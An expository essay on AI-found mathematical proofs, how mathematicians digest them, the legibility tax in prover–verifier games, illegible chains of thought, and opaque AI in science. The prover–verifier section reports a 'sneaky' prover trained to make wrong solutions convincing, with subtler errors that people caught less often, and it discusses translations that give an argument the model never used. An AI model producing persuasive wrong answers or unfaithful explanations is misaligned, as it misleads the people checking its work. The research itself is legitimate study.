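1. Build a flow around an axis that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks towards one point and speeds up.
2. Put this flow into the equation and divide what is left over into two pieces. One fades faster than any power of the remaining time, 1 − t, so it can go into a smooth force.
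3. Cancel the other piece by adding rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow.

Pulses can do this because the equation multiplies the velocity by itself. A wave that swings between −1 and 1 averages to zero, but its square averages to one half. So waves too fast to change the average velocity can still push on the larger flow. Lei and Ren prove that the leftover piece has a suitable form for this and need not be small. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) deals with the pulses.

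Almost none of this was clear to the first readers. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing", but that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He complained that it didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea might be useful elsewhere. He did not doubt the theorem, since the Lean code had compiled, but he couldn't get these explanations from the code, which in places proves things differently from the paper.

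Lei and Ren's first paper appeared later that month. By late October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong was reporting that specialist groups had largely grasped the strategy. They started with an advantage because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing forced blowups for several years, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI tools.

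Some of the follow-up work didn't require much understanding of the proof. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, showed within weeks that there is a blowup close to every smooth flow. They clear a small patch of the given flow and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution, placed so that the two never interact. This construction mainly requires that OpenAI's solution exists and occupies a limited region. A published extension is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because it may use the theorem without adapting the method.

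Research on where the method fails is better evidence. Many experts cared most about blowup without a force, and Scientific American reported that nobody could tell whether the proof would extend to it, since forcing was so crucial to the method. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* bears on this question because it concerns flows like OpenAI's but with an analytic force, meaning one whose values in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force can't be analytic, because it is zero outside a limited region but not everywhere inside it. A force that is zero everywhere is analytic, so the paper's setting includes unforced flows. If such flows always stay regular, as the title indicates, nobody can get an unforced blowup of this shape just by improving the construction until the force disappears. People have to know what the force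 does in the argument to reach a conclusion like that, and they couldn't learn this from a certificate.

### Digestion

Terence Tao uses "digestion" to mean reorganising, simplifying and connecting a proof after it is known to be correct. In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he counted exposition, refereeing, publication and "canonicalization" as parts of digestion. Canonicalization happens when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof" (Tao, quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

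In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number. In 1980 Donald Newman found a proof that needs only basic complex analysis, and in 1997 Don Zagier presented it in four pages. Mathematicians had understood the theorem well long before 1980, so digestion has many stages, and the last can come decades after the first.

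On 20 November 2026, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in decreasing order of how digested they were:

1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had shown that the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Their paper was human-readable.
2. Alpöge and Buckmaster had done the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. People could technically read this paper, and its general strategy was broadly clear, but it still needed a proper, professional write-up.
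3. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation existed only as Lean code.

The order depends partly on what readers already knew, and not on how certain the results were, since all three came with Lean proofs. The second proof follows a route that experts had expected. It builds an approximate solution numerically, in this case one that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and then proves that an exact solution lies close to it. A specialist who hears that description can guess much of the rest, but nobody could do this for the third proof.

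### The Riemann proof after two weeks

Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it had become two different things. The Riemann hypothesis was the clearest example at the time. Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Michael Rubinstein, who had also checked the code, published a 164-page guide to the proof the day after its release and a 265-page version a day later. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the guide as a work in progress, written with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version was still the latest in late November.

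The outline of the proof is now fairly clear. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros of the zeta function on one vertical line in the complex plane. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and a zero to the right of the line would add one that grows faster than √x. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood deductions from it. The estimate is an upper limit, only slightly above √x, on certain combinations of sums over primes. It holds on ranges from Y to Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large values of Y. A zero to the right of the line would eventually break the limit in one of these ranges, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

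The estimate is much harder to explain. It depends on a chain of about √x theta lifts and on results from several advanced parts of number theory. Root.cz reports that Rubinstein sets out the basic argument in 15 steps, and that one central idea is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest example of such a conflict, a whole number is divisible by a million and lies strictly between minus a million and a million, so it must be zero. People still can't explain simply how a similar conflict arises at the end of a long chain of theta lifts. Rubinstein's guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of them outright, but it works through the simplest case in full.

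On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its argument. Holtz takes a sum over primes, samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the weighted total stays below a certain limit. The weight at j⁴ is 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so each sample represents the gap after it. MeteoWeb is not a very careful source, since it repeats Alpöge's joke about 250,000 pages as fact, but it agrees with the other accounts that the note proves this implication and leaves the proof that the total stays below the limit to the Lean code.

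A specialist can now summarise the proof and say where the difficulty lies, but it is less clear whether anyone can adapt it. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some further families of functions. According to Root.cz, its Lean code assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to check that these match the published versions. Even if they do, an AI system may have adapted the proof, in which case the extension is weak evidence of what people understand. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* claims that Fields medallists, at least, are starting to understand the proof, but names none.

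### Whether understanding is only delayed

Recent cases give some support to the optimistic view that certification now comes first and understanding follows. Specialists grasped the strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof in about seven weeks and the outline of the Riemann proof in less than two weeks. Head Topics reports that Alpöge wants to work out the whole argument himself and put it into readable form. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. That would still be quick compared with the prime number theorem.

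However, these are two of the most famous problems in mathematics, so many experts dropped other work to study them. The Robbins conjecture was less important, and no one ever explained its proof. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October are a better test of the optimist's claim. If mathematicians still don't understand most of them in five years, it will be wrong to say that understanding is only delayed.

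Specialists also spent weeks reading the paper, and nobody has published a price for that time, although the 88 hours of computing have one. The reward for that work is small. Lei and Ren state that they "claim no original mathematical contribution", and a young mathematician can't build a career on such papers. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on digestion. Both proposals are based on the assumption that digestion won't keep up without new incentives, which seems right.

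Mathematicians can leave a field when understanding doesn't keep up with new proofs. In the 1970s, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. Some warned students to stay away because he was solving all the open problems, though he thought plenty of work remained. His papers made the subject hard to enter because they presented theorems without conveying his way of thinking. For his later work on geometrization, he circulated notes, gave lectures and helped others learn the background, and that field grew. People now fear that AI systems will have the effect Thurston had on foliations, but he could correct it by explaining his thinking.

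A more serious objection is that some understanding comes only from searching for a proof. As Defector argues, mathematicians who struggle with a conjecture learn which techniques are promising and come up with new conjectures along the way. Rav's example of Goldbach's conjecture supports this. If a machine had settled it in 1900, people might have had less reason to invent the methods that came from failing to prove it. But they might also have found equally good methods in the machine's proof. We can't know which would have happened, but any loss of understanding would be permanent rather than a delay.

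### Explanations written by AI systems

AI systems could reduce the work of understanding a proof if they could write the explanations themselves. Their record so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents drafted the Navier–Stokes paper, which Buckmaster called "a terribly written paper". He also told NPR that his own rushed papers, which relied heavily on AI, were not very well written, although the introduction had all the key ideas. The Euler paper also relied heavily on AI, but two months later Tao called it human-readable.

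For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had help from three AI systems and Holtz from ChatGPT. Volunteers have also produced the two AI-assisted accounts of more than a thousand pages each, which link the mathematics to the code step by step. Root.cz reports that no independent reader has reviewed either in full. The most useful of these documents are those where a mathematician decided what to leave out. This may be due more to how little time the AI systems had, or what people asked them for, than to the limits of what they can do. One model helped cut 17 million lines to 76,000, so it can evidently identify some unnecessary steps.

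Explanations are harder to check than proofs. Lean's kernel rejects a false step, but no program rejects a false claim about which step is key. A fluent account that misidentifies the main idea could mislead readers for a long time, especially if they are reassured by knowing that the theorem is true. The way to test an explanation is to give it to mathematicians who haven't seen the proof and set them problems. For instance, they could try to say which of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses would fail for a function with zeros off the line, and someone could compare their answers with the code.

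## What is lost when a result is made easier to follow

Explanations leave things out. Michael Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is shorter than the code partly because it proves none of its thirteen hypotheses. Other omissions are harder to notice. A simpler proof may establish a weaker theorem, and a plain statement of a theorem may drop a condition. An AI system trained to write clearly may solve fewer problems, or its clear account may not match how it reached the answer. If nobody finds a readable form for a correct result, other people may never use it.

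### Weaker theorems with shorter proofs

How many guests must a party have before it is certain to include either k people who all know one another or k people who are all strangers? For k = 3 the answer is six. For any k, a short argument shows that 4ᵏ guests are enough:

1. Pick a guest, and divide the others into people this guest knows and people this guest doesn't know.
2. Send the smaller group home, and label the guest "knows" or "doesn't know" according to which group stayed.
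3. Pick someone from the group that stayed, and repeat.

Each round removes about half of the guests, so a party of 4ᵏ = 2²ᵏ guests lasts 2k rounds. A guest labeled "knows" knows everyone picked later, and a guest labeled "doesn't know" knows none of them. At least k of the 2k picked guests have the same label, so those k either all know one another or are all strangers.

For k = 3 this gives 64 guests, more than ten times the number needed. In 1935 Paul Erdős and George Szekeres got slightly below 4ᵏ with a more careful argument, but for 88 years nobody could replace the 4 with a smaller number. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe reduced it to about 3.993, for large enough k. Their paper is more than 50 pages long, so anyone who insisted on a one-page proof would have had to keep the 4. The improvement grows with k, and by k = 10,000 it would be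 a factor of about 40 million.

A simple proof may also cover only a special case. Euclid's method shows that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on contains infinitely many primes. If you multiply together any list of such primes, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1, the new number is 3 more than a multiple of 4. At least one of its prime factors must be too, and that factor can't be on the list. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved the same for every sequence with a fixed gap, unless its first term and the gap share a factor, but he needed the L-functions now named after him. M. Ram Murty showed in 1988 that for some of these sequences, such as 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, no proof of Euclid's type exists, on one precise definition of that type.

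### Missing conditions and missing difficulty

People often drop conditions when they shorten a statement. For example, "solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up" leaves out the outside force in OpenAI's theorem, so it seems to cover the unforced case too. This loss is usually easy to avoid, in this case by adding "under a suitable force".

A complete and correct exposition can still hide which steps are hard. Tao argues that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, that show the reader where to slow down. AI polishing can remove these signs along with the typos. Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand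 Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers, and eventually sought them out.

Tao is not a typical reader, though, and many others presumably gave up on those papers. An author could also give the same information deliberately by saying which step took three months. That is harder when an AI system found the proof, because current systems reveal little about how they solved a problem, and the companies that own them keep much of the rest secret.

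### Correct results that nobody reads

If you add √−5 to the whole numbers, 6 has two different factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Some number systems of this kind do have unique factorisation, and Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured, in effect, that there are only nine. Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher, published a proof in 1952. Experts found the paper hard to follow, thought it contained a serious gap and disregarded it. Heegner died in 1965, and Alan Baker and Harold Stark proved the result later that decade. Stark then went back to Heegner's paper and found the proof essentially correct.

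Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before they check its steps. This saves a lot of time, and most papers that smell like Heegner's did are probably wrong. But mathematicians who judge this way will sometimes reject a correct proof because of how its author wrote it.

AI systems have made the problem larger. In August 2026 Tao reported that the website for Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. He thought many were likely to be correct, but for a substantial number no expert had volunteered to check the proof, and some of the submitters had said they weren't qualified to check it themselves. He suggested that journals might automatically flag submissions with incoherent exposition, as they now do with plagiarism. That would save referees' time, but it would probably have stopped Heegner's paper. Less is lost when a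 result comes with a Lean proof, because other mathematicians can rely on the theorem even if no journal will print the paper.

### Prover–verifier games and the legibility tax

Training an AI system to be clear can make it worse at finding answers. This loss is called the "legibility tax", a name best known from an OpenAI experiment that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They credit the idea to a 2022 essay by their co-author Jan Leike.

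Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for right answers. The model became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, tried several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The judges were reliable on solutions from before the training, but slower and less accurate on later ones, especially for problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

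To make solutions easier to check, they set up a game between two models, a large prover and a much smaller verifier. Each round has three stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns points for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.
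3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and start again.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2. The first solution is 3 above the average, so it earns 3 points if it is correct and loses 3 if it isn't. The last two are below average, so each loses a point even if it is correct. The prover is therefore penalized for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow, which presumably accounts for part of the legibility tax.

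By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report an accuracy of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

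Whether clearer solutions are worth a loss in accuracy depends on how much harm mistakes do. For example, a model that writes clear solutions might solve 60 of 100 problems, while a less clear model solves 80. If a judge can perfectly sort right from wrong in the clear model's solutions but can't sort the other's at all, the judge gets 60 right answers from the clear model, and 80 right answers mixed with 20 wrong ones from the other. The clear model is then more useful if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. Real judges make mistakes even on clear solutions, which makes the clear model less attractive. Scientists face a similar choice when they consider replacing an opaque model with a simple formula.

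The most encouraging result is that the improvement carried over to people, although only a small model had judged the solutions during training. The sneaky prover's skills seem to have carried over too. In later rounds its errors became narrower, such as a single mistake in turning words into an equation, and people caught fewer of them. This finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The judges also saw one solution at a time, without the opposing argument they would hear in a debate.

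The game worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Training a system to satisfy an equally capable checker may therefore do little to make its solutions readable to anyone less capable.

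The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers and gave judges only 45 seconds. A judge with ten minutes might have coped with the messier solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also tested their verifiers against only a few kinds of attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a stricter approach called Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed verifier, specified by hand, must withstand every possible prover.

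### Letting one model solve and another explain

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write readable solutions, because their model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its work into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver for right answers only. Then they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, but it lost points if it made a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky translator, which knew the right answer, argued for wrong ones. These were the results on 1,024 grade-school problems:

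| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss in accuracy almost disappeared, but the comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without working the problem out first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. All the models were small and several years old. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

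Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, and 99.8% of the translations passed that test. But a translation can pass and still give a completely different argument. In mathematics this does little harm, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who found it. But if someone wants to know why an AI system recommended a drug or changed a program, an argument that the system never used may mislead them.

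### Reasoning that people can't read

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. Developers usually train these reasoning models by rewarding right answers, so the training does not favor readable working. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models. Apart from Claude, they often produced illegible working followed by a readable answer, and the working became less legible on harder questions.

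When Jose made models continue from only the legible parts of their working, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests the illegible parts contained something the models needed. But the cuts may also have removed useful intermediate results, or left broken text that the models had never learned to continue. Jose also had models answer the same questions repeatedly, and found no correlation between how legible the working was and whether the answer was right.

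That second result fits a rival explanation, that illegible text is mostly a by-product of training. When an attempt succeeds, the reward strengthens everything in it, including words that contributed nothing, so pointless habits can spread just because they occurred in successful attempts. If that is what happened, developers could make the working legible without losing accuracy, but if the illegible text helps the model reach its answers, they would have to accept some loss of accuracy, known as a legibility tax.

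Researchers have studied language mixing, a mild form of the problem, more closely. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to maths problems in Chinese, about seven times per problem on average. Some switches had an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives, and the model can write it as one unit of text instead of two. Other switches came when the model was stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem.

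Li and colleagues then blocked the model from writing English. Its accuracy on one set of problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that mixing languages helped there. But not all switching helped. On questions from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. They also trained a small program to predict which switches would help, and using it raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

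Two other studies are harder to interpret. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing increases with the difficulty of the task, which could mean either that the model needs both languages or that it is struggling. *x1* (2026) found slightly better results where mixing had increased than where it had decreased, but this is only a correlation. Someone who knows both languages can also read mixed text, so this research is weak evidence about text that no one can understand.

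For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and recorded whether the small models could use it to finish the problem. Across 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to give slightly less help (a correlation of −0.39).

In their abstract, they go further and claim that the best-performing models rank lowest, but the detailed rankings don't support this as a general rule. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third for accuracy, came first. Brevity didn't guarantee helpfulness either. Gemma-3-12B wrote about an eighth as much as OpenReasoning-32B but came 7th, while OpenReasoning-32B came 2nd. No people took part, and human readers may need different things than a small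 language model does.

### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

A machine may also use ideas that people have never put into words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that its network contains many human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

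They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal space. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction that separated them. Two filters then removed unsuitable candidates:

- **Teachability.** An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
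- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games.

The first stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 out of 1,000. Many of those removed were already familiar or worked in only one position, so this doesn't mean that people couldn't learn 98% of what AlphaZero knows.

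Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

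In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first put it on a square where Black would attack it with a pawn, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, that weakness lets White give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position.

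All four grandmasters improved, but the study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about one time in 18. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. The researchers could check this for the AI student, because they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games and it learned much less, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters.

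Schut and colleagues did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were. They found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, and their rough description of one, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", would help a player very little. The study is modest evidence that experts can learn to use ideas from outside human practice, but the grandmasters learned these ideas from examples. Stating them in words would have made them easier to pass on but lost most of their precision.

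### When rewriting adds something

Preparing a result for other people can also improve it. Vladimir Voevodsky found the false lemma in his paper while lecturing on it, and Luke Sernau and his colleagues cut more than 99% of the lines in the Riemann proof without weakening its theorems. Tao thinks results reach their natural generality only when people restate them for textbooks and reference works.

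In 2024, for example, Sergey Norin and colleagues shortened the 2023 proof of the theorem about party guests by replacing its central procedure with a simple induction. This made it easier to see how the bound depended on certain quantities that can be chosen freely in the argument. By choosing better ones, they reduced 3.993 to 3.8, a much larger improvement than the 2023 proof had made on 4.

Later that year the four mathematicians who wrote the 2023 paper, working with others, found another proof that was also significantly shorter than their first. It works for any fixed number of possible relationships between guests, such as three if any two guests can be friends, colleagues or strangers. For three or more relationships, nobody had made an improvement of this kind since 1935.

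## Scientific results that have no proof

A shortened proof has to pass the same kernel as the original, so mathematicians can rework an argument freely and find out at once whether it still holds. In science, no program can confirm that a drug kills a bacterium, or that a storm will strengthen tonight, by applying rules to symbols, because the answer depends on the bacterium or the storm. Companies are already using in medicine and materials science the same AI models that solve mathematical problems, according to Hindustan Times, though these fields have nothing comparable to Lean.

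A formal proof can only cover a model of the physical world, so confidence in an empirical claim has to come from successful predictions, experiments that could have refuted it, and other people repeating those experiments. That confidence builds slowly. Suppose a method has made 300 predictions and all were right. A method that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a run, so the record is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. Even this conclusion holds only if the next case is of the same kind as the first 300.

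### Opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. A process is essentially opaque if a person could never know all of this, given the limits of human minds. Humphreys was writing about simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could follow.

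Neural networks are opaque in a further way. The programmers of a simulation wrote down its equations, so they know the rules even if they can't follow every step. Nobody writes down the procedure a neural network follows. It develops during training, as a program adjusts a large collection of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that anyone can inspect the weights, but in general nobody can say what they mean in terms of proteins or storms.

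### Discovery with an opaque model

Duede argues that not knowing how a neural network works often doesn't matter. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea, the "context of discovery", from the reasons for accepting it, the "context of justification". If scientists use a network only to find an idea, and then establish it by other means, nobody has to know how the network works.

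His best example comes from knot theory. A knot here is a closed loop of string, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you move the string without cutting it. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues wanted to know whether an algebraic invariant called the signature was related to certain geometric ones. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a relationship. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. Mathematicians used these to guess a formula, then revised it after finding knots that violated it. Their proof of the revised formula doesn't depend on the network.

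Duede's other example is weaker. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random place with an aftershock above a random place without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.85, and the best existing theory scored 0.583. They also found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede describes this as novel insight into earthquakes.

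In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a formula with two adjustable numbers, compared with more than 13,000 in the network. The formula used only the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The network's success was therefore more a sign that the existing theory was poor than a sign of hidden structure. This doesn't refute Duede's general argument, because if the later check is good, a misleading suggestion only wastes time. But one of his reasons for accepting a new theory is that it predicts better than the existing one, and here that was a low standard.

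The argument also requires a second way to establish the result that someone is willing to carry out. Mathematicians can prove a conjecture and chemists can test a compound, but a forecaster has to issue a hurricane warning before anyone can confirm it. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, and gives protein structure prediction as an example.

### Protein structures that nobody will check

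A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

The main evidence for AlphaFold 2 is a blind test held in 2020, in which teams predicted protein structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

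DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand for each one determined by experiment. Most will never be checked experimentally, so biologists have to rely on AlphaFold's track record and the confidence score it gives each part of a structure. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data for about a hundred proteins. Most predictions were very good, but about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were off by more than 2 ångströms, which is too much for detailed drug design. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. This works well for a biologist already planning an experiment, but not for someone who wants to use a million structures at once.

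AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how other molecules attach to a protein. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues tested it and similar programs by changing the amino acids that hold a molecule in place, so that the molecule should no longer attach there. The programs often still put it in its old position. Tests on natural proteins hadn't revealed this fault, because a natural protein known to hold a molecule has the amino acids needed to hold it.

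### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conventional weather forecasts use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeat this step to forecast several days ahead. They are much faster and often more accurate on average, but good average accuracy is weak evidence that they predict the rarest storms well.

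Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can predict storms stronger than those it was trained on. They trained the model, FourCastNet, on several versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. One version was complete. Another left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, because stronger storms have lower pressure. A third kept the strong storms but left out the same amount of data at random, to show whether having less data affected the results. They trained the model five times on each version and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

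For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the models trained on strong storms reached a pressure below 970, the threshold for Category 5 in these data, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weaken at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 for all five days. The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken.

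However, all these versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, and they predicted the storms' paths about equally well. Anyone who chose a model by its everyday record would have had no reason to avoid the one that failed. Its forecasts gave no warning either, since it predicted a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

The models could apply what they had learned from storms in one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues trained other versions on data that left out strong storms in just one ocean, either the Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions predicted Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because they work differently.

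A similar transfer may explain a successful AI forecast of extreme rain in Dubai in April 2024. About 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The highest such figure in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The evidence suggests that the models learned from comparable storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

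Other recent studies disagree about AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every local heat, cold and wind record in 2020, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate than a leading physics-based model on average, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record.

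*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison was unfair. The AI models compared each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise the average squared error, which favours the middle of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 36 and 40 degrees are equally likely, such a model should forecast 38, and so predict no new record if the existing one is 39. The paper therefore tests AI models that produce many possible forecasts against a physics-based system that does the same. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's figure to 9–16%, although the AI models remained better on other measures.

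This is good evidence that the earlier comparison exaggerated the weakness of AI models, but it doesn't overturn the result of the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues defined a record by comparison with the same place and month from 1979 to 2017, so a record heatwave in London may resemble hotter weather from other places in the training data. Sun and colleagues, however, removed strong tropical storms everywhere from the training data.

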